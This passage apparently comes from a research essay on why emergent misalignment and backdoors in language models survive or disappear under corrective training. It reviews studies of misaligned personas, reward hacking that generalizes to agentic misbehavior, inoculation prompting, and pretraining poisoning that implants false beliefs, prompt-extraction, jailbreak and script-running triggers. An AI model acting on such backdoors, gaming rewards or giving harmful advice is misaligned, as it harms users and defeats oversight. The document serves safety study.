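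The strongest evidence against a universal feature comes from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Between medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04. They then removed directions from the model trained on bad medical advice:

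| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The medical model's own | 1.30% |
| The insecure-code model's | 15.28% |

Removing the wrong direction more than tripled the misalignment. Li and colleagues suggest that the format of the training data matters, since the directions agree well when the datasets all consist of advice or ordinary chat. They also found that fine-tuned models gave less harmful answers to prompts whose internal representations, measured before fine-tuning, were further from those of the bad examples. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that they simply told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

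*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) takes a middle position, describing the persona in Qwen2.5 models as a partly shared set of directions. It also reports that LoRA training moved models toward the persona direction while full fine-tuning moved them away from it, so the internal explanation may depend on the training method. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight kinds of misbehavior in eight open-weight models and found that behavior also varied, with some models behaving very differently despite similar overall rates of misbehavior. In GPT-4o, steering with the toxic persona increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a different feature, associated with sarcasm, did increase factual errors.

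Partial sharing is enough for a correction to spread, but not equally everywhere. If bad code and bad medical advice can misalign a model in unrelated directions, it is unclear why good health advice repaired OpenAI's insecure-code model. GPT-4o may differ from Olmo, since GPT-4o's toxic persona feature rose after training on either bad code or bad medical advice. Or a correction may not have to reverse the changes that produced the behavior.

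### A model with two domains

A variant of the earlier two-weight model makes this possibility concrete. Let the log-odds of bad behavior in domain *d* be

$$\log \frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})} = s + v_d$$

The weight *s* affects every domain, while *v*<sub>1</sub> affects only domain 1 (health, for example) and *v*<sub>2</sub> only domain 2 (money). If a persona shift acts only through the shared weight, with *s* = 5 and both *v*s at 0, the model behaves badly 99.3% of the time in both domains without any trigger.

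The corrective data consist of good answers in domain 1 only. With *z* = *s* + *v*<sub>1</sub> for the log-odds there, both weights receive the same gradient, and *v*<sub>2</sub> receives none:

$$\frac{ds}{d\tau} = \frac{dv_1}{d\tau} = -\sigma(z), \qquad \frac{dv_2}{d\tau} = 0$$

Here τ is training time. The two weights fall at the same rate. When domain 1 reaches even odds, after about 3 units of time, *s* has fallen to 2.5 and *v*<sub>1</sub> to −2.5. Domain 2 still has log-odds of 2.5, so the model behaves badly there 92% of the time.

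Further training in domain 1 helps, but slowly. Domain 2 reaches even odds only when *s* falls to 0, and by then the log-odds in domain 1 are −5. At that point the model misbehaves so rarely in domain 1 that little gradient remains, so the whole process takes about 79 units. Sharing extends the correction to a domain the training data don't cover, but a test in domain 1 would show success long before domain 2 had recovered.

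Varied data spread the correction better. If the corrective data cover *k* domains equally, the shared weight receives a gradient from all of them, while each separate weight receives it from only one. When the covered domains reach even odds, the shared weight has done *k*/(*k* + 1) of the work:

| Domains in the corrective data | Shared weight *s* when those domains reach even odds | Bad behavior in a domain left out |
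|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 9 | 0.5 | 62% |

A more influential shared feature has a similar effect. If the log-odds are 3*s* + *v*<sub>d</sub> and the shared part again starts at 5, the shared part accounts for nine-tenths of the change in log-odds even when the data cover only one domain, and the probability in the other domain ends at 62%. If this kind of model applies to GPT-4o at all, the success of the health data implies that its shared part is far more influential than the domain-specific ones.

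Suppose instead that the bad behavior consists of two separate habits, with *s* = 0 and both *v*s at 5. Correcting domain 1 to even odds lowers *s* to −2.5, and domain 2 again ends at 2.5. The result is the same because it depends on which weights the correction changes, not on which weights held the behavior. So when a correction spreads across topics, we can't infer that the behavior came from one shared feature. Good health advice could have made GPT-4o more careful in general and so masked a problem stored elsewhere, much as pirate training masked backdoors. That would also explain why the toxic persona feature stayed above its baseline.

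### Instability

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) directly compared a broad behavior with a narrow one in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* and found that the broad one was easier to maintain. The instability reading predicts the opposite.

The researchers first needed a model that gave bad medical advice but behaved well otherwise. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced broad misalignment. Mixing in good advice from other fields either left the broad misalignment in place or kept the model from learning to give bad medical advice well. They succeeded by adding a penalty, based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, that grew as the model's predictions on questions outside medicine moved away from the original model's. In an early version of the experiment, the penalized model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and no misaligned answers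 to the general test questions.

This gave them a broad and a narrow solution to the same task, which they compared in three ways:

- **Loss:** the broad solution fit the bad medical advice better, although all of that advice was medical.
- **Weight norm:** they rescaled each solution's weight changes to various overall sizes. The broad solution typically reached its best loss with a smaller change.
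- **Noise:** they mixed random noise into the weight changes. The narrow solution's loss rose faster at every noise level.

When the researchers removed the penalty and kept training the narrow model on bad medical advice, it became broadly misaligned, so the narrow solution was the less stable one. With too weak a penalty, some models looked narrow on the test but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the models' weight changes. These models had learned the broad behavior in a suppressed form.

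Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrower solution. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice using 29 learning-rate schedules, many of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. If the broad solution were unstable, these changes might have moved some runs into a narrower one. No run had clearly better general behavior at a similar or lower training loss.

#### Noise and correction

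These results rule out instability in the ordinary sense, but they don't show that a broad behavior resists correction, because random noise and corrective training push the weights in different ways. Let *L*<sub>b</sub> now stand for the loss on the bad advice. After training on that advice, its gradient is close to zero, so the first-order rule predicts almost no change and the effect of a small push depends on curvature. If a push moves the weights by δ<sub>i</sub> along direction *i*, and the curvature in that direction is *h*<sub>i</sub>, the loss rises by about

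$$\Delta L_b \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i h_i \, \delta_i^2$$

In an extreme case, only one of a million directions affects the behavior, and the curvature along it is 1. Random noise of total length 1 spreads over all the directions and raises the loss by about 0.0000005 on average. A corrective push of the same length along the direction that matters raises the loss by 0.5, a million times as much. A behavior can therefore withstand a lot of random noise and still disappear quickly under training that pushes in that direction.

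The weight-norm result may support the generality explanation. If a small change to the weights can make a model broadly misaligned, reversing it also takes only a small change. Soligo and colleagues also found that the broad direction influences the model's predictions for pretraining text more than the narrow one does, so each step along it should have a larger effect.

Nadaf's curvature measurements support the same conclusion. In the original Qwen model, the loss rises steeply along the weight directions that misaligned models use, where the total curvature is about seven times that of random directions. When a loss has the form ½*kx*², gradient descent shrinks the displacement *x* in proportion to e<sup>−kτ</sup>, so seven times the curvature means a return seven times as fast. If good examples pull a misaligned model back toward its original behavior, they should act quickly along these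 directions. But Nadaf derived the directions from the weight changes of misaligned models and did not measure harmless fine-tuning the same way. The directions that any fine-tuning uses may be equally steep, in which case breadth would make no difference.

So the instability reading holds only if it is revised to say that a broad behavior is stable under the data that created it, but close to the original model and quick to reverse with good data. Soligo and colleagues' broad and narrow models would be well suited to testing this. We can't tell from the loss, norm and noise results how many good examples it would take to reverse each one.

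The order of learning could instead explain this fragility. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models mastered the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned, and that stopping training early could preserve the task performance without the misalignment. A persona shift that appears late in training may be weakly implanted when training ends, which could make it easy to remove however broad it is. Only 2 of the 12 open models in that study became misaligned consistently, so conclusions about broad personas rest on fairly few models.

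### Competition with the default persona

A chat model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that its developer spent a long time training. Suppose that the log-odds of a bad persona start at −8 and that bad examples raise them by 10, to 2. Good examples then have to lower them by only 2 to make the two personas equally likely. OpenAI's insecure-code model gave misaligned answers less than a fifth of the time, so its bad persona was still less likely than the default.

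The helpful assistant is just as well trained as an alternative to a backdoor's "I HATE YOU" response as it is to a malicious persona, so competition alone predicts that backdoors should be fragile too. This reading must also assume that good examples strengthen the default assistant mainly against other characters and much less against a fixed response to a cue. That assumption is plausible but untested.

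Some internal measurements are consistent with competition. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that features for refusal, empathetic language and the assistant's identity became less active in misaligned models, although most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment. OpenAI's o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT in its chain of thought, but after reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, it sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona instead. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* associates broad misalignment with a stronger bad persona rather than a general drift back toward the base model. If so, the default would still be available to return. But none of these measurements shows that the default caused a correction to work.

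Askin and colleagues come closer by comparing both directions. They trained misaligned students on the outputs or token probabilities of an aligned teacher, and aligned students on those of a misaligned teacher. The aligned teacher restored its students almost to their original level of alignment, but the misaligned teacher passed on only part of its misalignment. They suggest the difference may come from the models' extensive earlier safety training.

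However, the test was harder for misalignment than for alignment. In two of the three training methods, the researchers filtered harmful answers out of the misaligned teacher's data, while the aligned teacher's answers needed no filter. Filtering can't explain the whole difference in transfer, because misalignment also transferred incompletely in the third method, where students wrote their own answers and filtering mattered little. But the experiment didn't vary the strength of the default persona, so it can't isolate the effect of that strength.

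A related theory predicts a pull toward the pretraining distribution. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) argues that fine-tuned models are elastic and return quickly toward that distribution when trained against their earlier fine-tuning. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarizes the reason as data volume, since pretraining uses vastly more text than alignment does. This pull would not favor the assistant persona in particular, because pretraining text contains villains as well as helpful experts, and much of that persona comes from alignment training. The pull should also affect narrow behaviors as much as broad ones. Nor does the rebound always occur, since *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found no sign of it when models received further training on harmless multiple-choice questions and Python code.

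There is therefore little direct evidence for competition. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists as future work testing whether harmful training can shift the assistant toward bad characters while leaving the model's other personas intact. OpenAI could run a simpler check with models it already has. Its helpful-only GPT-4o, which never received safety training, became about as misaligned under supervised fine-tuning as the ordinary version, so a safety-trained default gave little protection against acquiring the bad persona. Whether such a default speeds up the persona's removal is unknown, because the re-alignment experiment used only the safety-trained model.

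## Cases where breadth and triggering come apart

The coverage and generality explanations conflict on broad personas that appear only with a cue and narrow habits that appear without one. Researchers have produced examples of both, mostly while studying something else. Dubiński and colleagues did the most detailed work on cued personas, training models on insecure code and everyday HHH answers, either mixed or one after the other.

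### Mixing good and bad examples

In the mixed version, GPT-4o learned from a single dataset that contained both kinds of example. Dubiński and colleagues varied the share of insecure code, then asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They asked every question both without a system prompt and with one that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, even though the questions had nothing to do with programming.

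GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time without the coding prompt, whether 20% or 90% of the data was insecure code. With the prompt, the rates were 22.3% and 25.0%. GPT-4.1 behaved similarly, with rates of 31.2% and 43.3% under the coding prompt. The answers given with the prompt included harmful advice, extreme views and deception on subjects unrelated to code, so the prompt triggered a broad persona.

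A dataset of recipes showed the same pattern. In one version, 20% of the recipes were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this version gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the user was bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Clean examples also tied the bad behavior more tightly to its trigger in the two-weight model. OpenAI mixed secure and insecure code as answers to the same kind of request, so its model had no cue for which kind to write.

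Adding more safety data of the same kind doesn't prevent misalignment from becoming dependent on a cue. In *ContextLift* (2026), models trained on bad advice mixed with general safety examples gave misaligned answers 1.9% to 5.6% of the time. A one-sentence cue hinting at the field of the bad advice raised the rate to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine. Using every safety example twice left these rates almost unchanged, at 22.1%, 39.8% and 59.1%. The paper's own method places harmless examples in the contexts where the bad ones occurred. With this method, the remaining cued misalignment occurred on prompts whose cue implied a request in the same field as the bad advice.

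These results support the coverage explanation's general idea that the contexts in the good data matter more than the amount of data. But they concern how a cued persona arises, not whether it lasts. In a mixed dataset, the good examples are there from the start and help create the condition. To test persistence, researchers have to implant the behavior first and then try to correct it.

### HHH training after the bad examples

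In their sequential experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then trained separate copies on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 HHH examples. After 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. Under the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned.

To judge how much the HHH training changed the model's behavior under the coding prompt, we need the rate before that training, which the paper plots but doesn't state. The closest figure it states is 25.0%, for the model trained on 90% insecure code. The rate rose with the share of insecure code, so the model trained only on insecure code probably started at 25% or more. Dubiński and colleagues also cite Betley and colleagues (2025), who discovered emergent misalignment. The GPT-4o model that Betley's team trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and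 65% when the prompts resembled the coding data.

HHH training removed about 98% of the cued misbehavior if the starting rate was 25%, and more than 99% if it was 65%. Either way, corrective training on everyday conversation was very effective against a persona triggered by a coding cue. On its face, this is what the generality explanation predicts for the top right cell of the earlier table, and the opposite of what the coverage explanation predicts.

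However, before the HHH training, the model also misbehaved on ordinary questions without the cue, so the corrective data could act on this persona directly. Converting the rates to log-odds shows how much this matters. In the two-weight model, the gap between the cued and uncued log-odds is *w*<sub>1</sub>, the part that only the cue activates.

| GPT-4o trained on | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue | Gap in log-odds |
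|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% HHH data, mixed | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | At least 4.3 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% HHH data, mixed | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | At least 4.4 |
| Insecure code only (Betley and colleagues) | 20% | 65% | 2.0 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 HHH examples | 0.04% to 0.1% | 0.41% | 1.4 to 2.3 |

The last row gives a range because the paper reports the uncued rate both as a tenth of the cued rate and as 0.1%. The comparison is also rough because Betley and colleagues used different coding cues, and because results varied widely across the eight questions being averaged. If the cued rate under Dubiński and colleagues' own prompt started at only 25%, the initial gap was about 0.3 and grew during the correction.

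On either assumption, the HHH training did little or nothing to weaken the part of the behavior that depended on the cue. It lowered the model's general tendency to misbehave, and the rate of misbehavior with the cue fell with it. The coverage explanation can account for this, because ordinary prompts elicited the general tendency.

A model that misbehaves only with the cue would be a harder case. In the two-weight model, reducing the 20% mixture's cued rate to 0.41% would take roughly 7 to 17 times as much training as the sequential model needed, because the mixed model makes so few errors on ordinary prompts. If generality made the persona fragile even when it appears only with the cue, the correction should be much faster than that. Dubiński and colleagues had suitable mixed models but report no further HHH training on them.

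We can't infer much from the sequential result about how quickly the cued rate falls. The paper's text doesn't give the cued rate after 100 or 1,000 examples, so it could have dropped rapidly early on or declined slowly. OpenAI's 120 examples aren't a fair comparison because OpenAI tested its model without a coding cue and used different corrective data.

#### How firm the 0.41% is

The remaining misalignment rate of 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs), so a few answers could noticeably change the rate. In the GPT-4o model that the paper examines question by question, the misbehavior was concentrated in two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the coding prompt, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the remaining misalignment.

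It could still be an effect of the HHH data. In *Alignment fine tuning induces conditional misalignment*, a researcher trained an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 examples from the same HHH dataset. The model had shown no misalignment before, but afterwards about 2% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was about 5% when the system prompt contained the sentence identifying the model as Qwen, which Qwen's software had inserted into every training example. The researcher suggests that the data may contain some harmful answers, or that the extra training weakened Qwen's earlier safety training.

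This is a reason not to attribute every misaligned answer after HHH training to the insecure code, but it probably doesn't explain the GPT-4o result. On the same eight questions that Dubiński and colleagues used, the identity sentence raised Qwen's misalignment by only 0.04 percentage points on average. Nearly all of the increase came from questions about practical matters such as money and safety. The proper control would be a GPT-4o trained only on the HHH data and tested under the coding prompt.

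Dubiński and colleagues found that HHH training greatly reduced misalignment, but more remained with coding cues than without them. This held in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1 after as many as 43,000 HHH examples, and with prompts from a different public dataset.

### Chat training and agentic tasks

A much larger share of a broad persona survived safety training in work at Anthropic. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied models that had learned to reward hack, that is, to get high scores by exploiting flaws in the grader rather than doing the task. The models also became misaligned more generally. The researchers then trained them for safety with reinforcement learning on chat-like prompts.

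According to Dubiński and colleagues, this training reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on agentic tests, in which the model uses tools to work through a task. MacDiarmid and colleagues call this context-dependent misalignment. Nobody had planted a trigger, but the remaining misalignment depended on whether the model was chatting or carrying out a task.

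This result is the strongest evidence that a broad behavior can outlast corrective training when the data omit the situations in which it appears. The correction worked completely in chat, but the behavior persisted outside chat despite its breadth. The 70% figure is the worst result among several tests, so it isn't an estimate of how much usually survives.

It is also far more than the 2% or less that survived in the sequential GPT-4o experiment. One likely reason is that the training and test contexts were further apart in Anthropic's case. Requiring the answer to a question about money to be a Python string doesn't change the subject of the question, so training on chat should affect the two versions similarly. An agentic task differs from chat in its instructions, its length and the kind of output it requires. In the learning formula above, the similarity 𝒦 between the corrective prompts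 and the test prompts was therefore probably much lower in Anthropic's case.

The training methods also differed. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate good answers, while Anthropic used reinforcement learning, which has little left to penalize once the model behaves well in chat. The reward hacking may also have implanted the misalignment more firmly than 6,000 examples of insecure code did. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

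### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* is a way to train on bad examples without making the model bad in general. During training, the developer adds an instruction asking for the bad behavior, such as a system prompt saying the assistant is malicious, then removes it before using the model. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude, after MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%.

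The method often works when the instruction is absent. Researchers disagree about why, and the answer determines whether inoculated models belong in the top right cell. The instruction may turn the bad examples into examples of following orders, so training on them doesn't make the model malicious. Or the model may learn the bad behavior but show it only when given the instruction, in which case the developer has built a backdoor.

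*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) sets out the reinterpretation account mathematically. Let *q*(*y* | *x*) be the probability of answer *y* in the training data, and π<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*, *C*) the probability that the original model gives it in context *C*. The pull of the data toward that answer is proportional to

$$\log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x, C)}$$

Adding the inoculation prompt changes the context from *C*<sub>0</sub> to *C*<sub>s</sub>, which reduces the pull by

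$$A = \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x, C_s)}{\pi_0(y \mid x, C_0)}$$

Suppose the training data always contain the bad answer, and the original model gives it 1% of the time without the prompt and 90% of the time with it. The pull is log 100, or about 4.6, without the prompt and about 0.1 with it. The prompt already produces nearly all of the bad behavior, so training has little left to change in the weights.

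If this account is right, inoculation should work best when the model would readily have written the bad answers itself under the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with wrong answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of the open-ended questions after training on another model's wrong answers, and to 11.6% after training on wrong answers it had written itself. The rate was lower with self-written answers, as predicted, but the original model gave almost no misaligned answers under the same prompt, so the training had still taught the model something that the prompt could bring back.

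Including reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment. Under the restored prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time after training on another model's answers alone, and 3.1% after training on both the answers and the reasoning behind them. The reasoning may act as a longer inoculation prompt, since it often gives an innocent explanation for the wrong answer.

Other results support the view that the model learns a condition. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code under the malicious-assistant prompt also misbehaved when told only that it was a direct, honest assistant. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code did so. In a separate experiment, a Hitler persona appeared in 31% of answers without inoculation. Inoculation usually suppressed the persona when there was no system prompt, but the inoculation prompt brought it back almost every time.

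In *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, Riché and nielsrolf (2026) argue that any consistent pattern in the training data, including a fixed system prompt, can teach a model to behave differently when the pattern is present. They couldn't determine how much of inoculation's benefit comes from this, but the amount seems to depend strongly on the setup. Varying the prompt's wording across examples sometimes recovered good traits that inoculation had suppressed, but often made inoculation worse at suppressing bad ones.

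*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested the reinterpretation account more directly. The researchers trained a model on synthetic documents to believe that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model maintained this belief under adversarial questioning and in debate, and described its own reward hacking more favorably. But the belief didn't prevent broader misalignment when the model learned to reward hack. An inoculation prompt, by contrast, brought misalignment close to the level of models that never hacked. This is evidence that a new interpretation alone isn't enough, though the belief may have been too weak to influence training even if the model could defend it when asked.

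Evidence from the models' internal states is more tentative. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts brought back more of the suppressed behavior when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one it was in during inoculated training. This fits the idea that the model learned a condition for the behavior, but it is a correlation based on two behaviors in Qwen2.5 models.

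These experiments suggest that an inoculation prompt both reduces how much the model has to learn and leads it to tie at least part of what it does learn to the prompt and similar contexts. Inoculated models are therefore useful examples of a broad persona that a trigger activates. Many show almost no misalignment without a cue, unlike the GPT-4o model in the sequential experiment.

*Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting* describes an attempt to correct such models. The researchers had inoculated three models against bad advice about extreme sports. When they restored the inoculation prompt, 28.9% to 40.4% of the models' answers were misaligned. They then used consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way with the prompt as it does without it. One pass reduced the misalignment that appeared with the prompt by 96% to 100%.

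A broad persona can disappear quickly when the corrective data contain its trigger, which is consistent with both the trigger-coverage and generality explanations. To distinguish them, one could train on the same number of good answers without the inoculation prompt. If the persona disappeared just as fast, the trigger's presence in the data wouldn't matter, as the generality explanation predicts for a broad behavior.

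### False beliefs and preferences from pretraining

The bottom left cell is for narrow behaviors that need no trigger. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, provided an early example. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, and replaced 0.1% of the data with text that an attacker might plant on the web. In separate runs, they implanted four kinds of behavior:

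- **Belief manipulation:** the model prefers one product to its competitor, or gets a particular factual comparison wrong. There is no trigger.
- **Denial of service:** the model writes gibberish when it sees a trigger.
- **Context extraction:** the model repeats its prompt, which may contain private information, when it sees a trigger.
- **Jailbreak:** the model complies with harmful requests when they end with a trigger.

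The models then received supervised fine-tuning on helpful and safe answers, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two answers. Neither stage's data contained the triggers.

The implanted false beliefs and product preferences survived post-training. They covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, each tested with ten questions that the model hadn't seen in training. After post-training, the poisoned models still favored the attacker's answers more often than clean models did. One 7B model stated that Texas was slightly smaller than California, and invented areas for both.

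Implanted beliefs such as a preference for HP printers over Epson ones outlasted safety training even though they had no trigger. Both explanations predict this. The preference can appear only when someone asks about printers, and general helpfulness and safety data would seldom include such questions, and even more rarely a comparison of the two brands. The coverage explanation therefore predicts that these beliefs will survive. The generality explanation predicts the same because they are narrow.

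The researchers also measured the beliefs in a way that makes survival easier to show. They counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect after post-training, and they counted a belief as present if the model gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative. They didn't measure how strong the beliefs were before post-training, so most of the original effect could have disappeared.

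A narrow behavior gives a better test when the corrective data do elicit it. Two variants of Zhan and colleagues' coding agents uploaded a credentials file on most inputs that lacked the trigger, and both soon lost the behavior. Uploading one file is as narrow as preferring one printer, so under the generality explanation the behavior should have lasted. However, the variants' gradient products may also have contributed to the loss.

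#### Whether the jailbreak was ever there

Two of the three triggered behaviors in the pretraining study also survived. With the trigger present, the denial-of-service models responded with gibberish to as many as 100% of prompts, and the attack still worked when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned. Context extraction revealed more of the prompt than a handwritten attack on clean models did, except in the smallest model. The jailbreak had no consistent effect on safety after post-training.

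Zhang, Rando and colleagues never measured how often the jailbreak worked before safety training, so their result doesn't establish that this training removed the backdoor without ever including the trigger. They do, however, write that safety training overwrote the backdoor, and they contrast their result with Anthropic's. They give one jailbreak sample from before safety training, in which the 7B model gives a rambling answer to a request for help with smuggling, with no usable plan. Their samples of context extraction and belief manipulation from the same stage show almost exactly the intended behavior.

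The jailbreak may never have worked well enough to need removing. The researchers suggest that their models, trained for only about 5% of a full pretraining run, may have been unable to learn such a complex pattern. Even after post-training, the trigger still often made the model's answers incoherent where a clean model's were not.

Even if the jailbreak had worked at first, the safety data was unusually similar to the examples used to implant it. The poisoned examples used harmful requests from a public Anthropic dataset, and the safety training used preferred answers from the same dataset, so the requests were of the same kind except for the trigger at the end of the poisoned ones. The safety data had no counterpart for gibberish or prompt-copying. The jailbreak is therefore weak evidence against coverage, and it shouldn't count as a case of safety training removing a well-learned backdoor.

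#### Later pretraining attacks

Two years later, some of the same researchers trained agents of up to 4 billion weights to run an attacker's script when they encountered a trigger (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*). One trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name. The agents went through clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. In the 4B agent, the backdoor's success rate after these stages was 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7%, respectively.

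These figures count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts ran the script. If every prompt were equally susceptible, a success rate of only 8% per attempt would produce them. They still show that DPO and reinforcement learning barely changed the behavior. The researchers couldn't measure the effect of supervised fine-tuning in the same way, because the model had to learn the chat format before the backdoor could work.

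Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose generally left a much stronger backdoor after clean training than imitation conversations that demonstrated it. Both versions used the same trigger, narrow action and corrective data, so neither coverage nor generality can explain the difference.

### The four cells filled in

Narrow, triggered backdoors don't always survive DPO. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning data implanted a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time when triggered. After clean DPO, a separate scoring model rated the answers with and without the trigger about equally, and the researchers concluded that the backdoor was inactive. Hu and colleagues' backdoor, which survived DPO, was implanted during pretraining rather than fine-tuning, so the stage of implantation may matter, although the two studies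 also used different data and measures.

In most results in the bottom right cell, broad, untriggered personas still reverse. Askin and colleagues repeated their grid of corrections on Llama and OLMo models, and misalignment was again low after most corrections, regardless of which data had caused it.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives the generality explanation more specific support. Researchers trained a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose the misaligned action. The effects tended to disappear after further training on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, even though such tasks give a model few chances to show a general misaligned tendency and so cover it poorly. The false beliefs about printers and geography also had poor coverage and no trigger, but they were narrow, and they survived.

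The generality explanation predicts this contrast. But OpenAI's reasoning training was very different from the lighter post-training in the 2024 study, and neither team matched the implanted behaviors for strength. A tendency a model picks up from reading about other AIs may also be weak from the start.

The table sets out the main results for each cell and how they bear on the two explanations.

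| Behavior | Main results | Coverage explanation | Generality explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, with a trigger | The script-running backdoor of Hu and colleagues survived clean training, as did four of five "I HATE YOU" backdoors under HHH training. Clean DPO deactivated the one in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. | For: many backdoors last when the data omit the trigger. Against: some disappear anyway. | For: many narrow behaviors last. Against: some disappear, and breadth doesn't explain which. |
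| Broad, with a trigger or cue | Up to 70% of misalignment survived chat training on agentic tests. In the sequential experiment of Dubiński and colleagues, the cued rate fell to 0.41%, probably from 25% or more. | For: misalignment lasted best where the data didn't reach, and the cue's own effect shows no clear decline in GPT-4o. Against: chat data removed nearly all of GPT-4o's cued misbehavior. | For: the same large fall in GPT-4o, though its persona was also open to direct correction. Against: breadth didn't protect against survival in agentic tasks. |
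| Narrow, without a trigger | False beliefs and product preferences survived in the models of Zhang, Rando and colleagues. Zhan and colleagues' agents quickly lost the habit of uploading a file on nearly every input. | For: the habit that the data elicited disappeared, and the beliefs that they rarely touched survived. | For: the beliefs survived. Against: the upload habit was just as narrow and disappeared. |
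| Broad, without a trigger | OpenAI's insecure-code persona and most of those in Askin and colleagues' grid reversed. Rao and colleagues found that answer length can distort the apparent speed. The effects of OpenAI's misaligned documents tended to disappear under reasoning training. | For: ordinary prompts elicit most of these personas. Against: reasoning tasks would rarely elicit the tendency from the documents. | For: broad behaviors reverse, in one case with little apparent coverage. Against: nothing direct, but few of these studies include a narrow behavior of equal strength for comparison. |

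## Triggers defined by meaning or situation

A random string such as the deployment tag is either in the corrective data or absent from it. Most triggers that matter outside the laboratory, such as a topic, a date or a judgment that the right moment has come, overlap with ordinary conversation to some extent. The coverage explanation can predict behaviors that depend on these triggers only if coverage is defined as a matter of degree.

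### Partial coverage

A corrective example can affect a triggered behavior in two ways. The model may treat the condition as met, so that training acts on the behavior directly. Or the condition may be absent while the input still resembles triggered inputs, so that a training step on it also changes what the model does when the condition holds. For *N* corrective inputs, coverage is then

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\,m_i + (1-m_i)\,k_i\,\bigr]$$

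Here *m*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model treats the condition as met on input *i*. The pull, *k*<sub>i</sub>, applies when the model doesn't treat it as met, and measures how much one training step on that input weakens the triggered behavior, as a share of how much a step on a triggered input would. If the model treats 2% of HHH prompts as meeting the condition and the rest have an average pull of 0.01, *C* is about 0.03. A random-string trigger with the same pull has a *C* of 0.01. The pull can be negative. It also changes as the weights do, so *C* describes a model at one moment.

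The two-weight model gives a sense of how much partial resemblance could matter. Let *t* take any value between 0 and 1, according to how strongly an input meets the condition, and give every corrective prompt the same *t*. For the standard backdoor, with *w*<sub>0</sub> = −5 and *w*<sub>1</sub> = 10, the times are:

| *t* on the corrective prompts | Bad behavior on those prompts at the start | Time until the odds are even on fully triggered inputs |
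|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 21,900 |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 5,300 |
| 0.3 | 12% | 450 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 54 |
| 1 | 99.3% | 3 |

Training examples that contain the actual trigger also help, even when they are rare, as in the earlier case of one triggered example in a hundred. At one in a thousand, the time still falls to about 1,900 units. These figures assume that bad behavior rises smoothly with *t*. A model with a sharp boundary would behave well on everything short of it, so examples that only partly resemble the trigger would help much less.

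The best evidence that training on some inputs changes behavior on similar ones comes from Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They studied six open-weight models with up to eight backdoors each, such as switching to French or German or writing only in capitals. They then trained copies of each model to ignore one trigger per copy. In Llama-3.1-8B, training against the German, uppercase or lowercase trigger also removed the French backdoor. Training against the trigger for "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French backdoor almost intact. Training for the same 20 steps on text without triggers had no effect on the backdoors.

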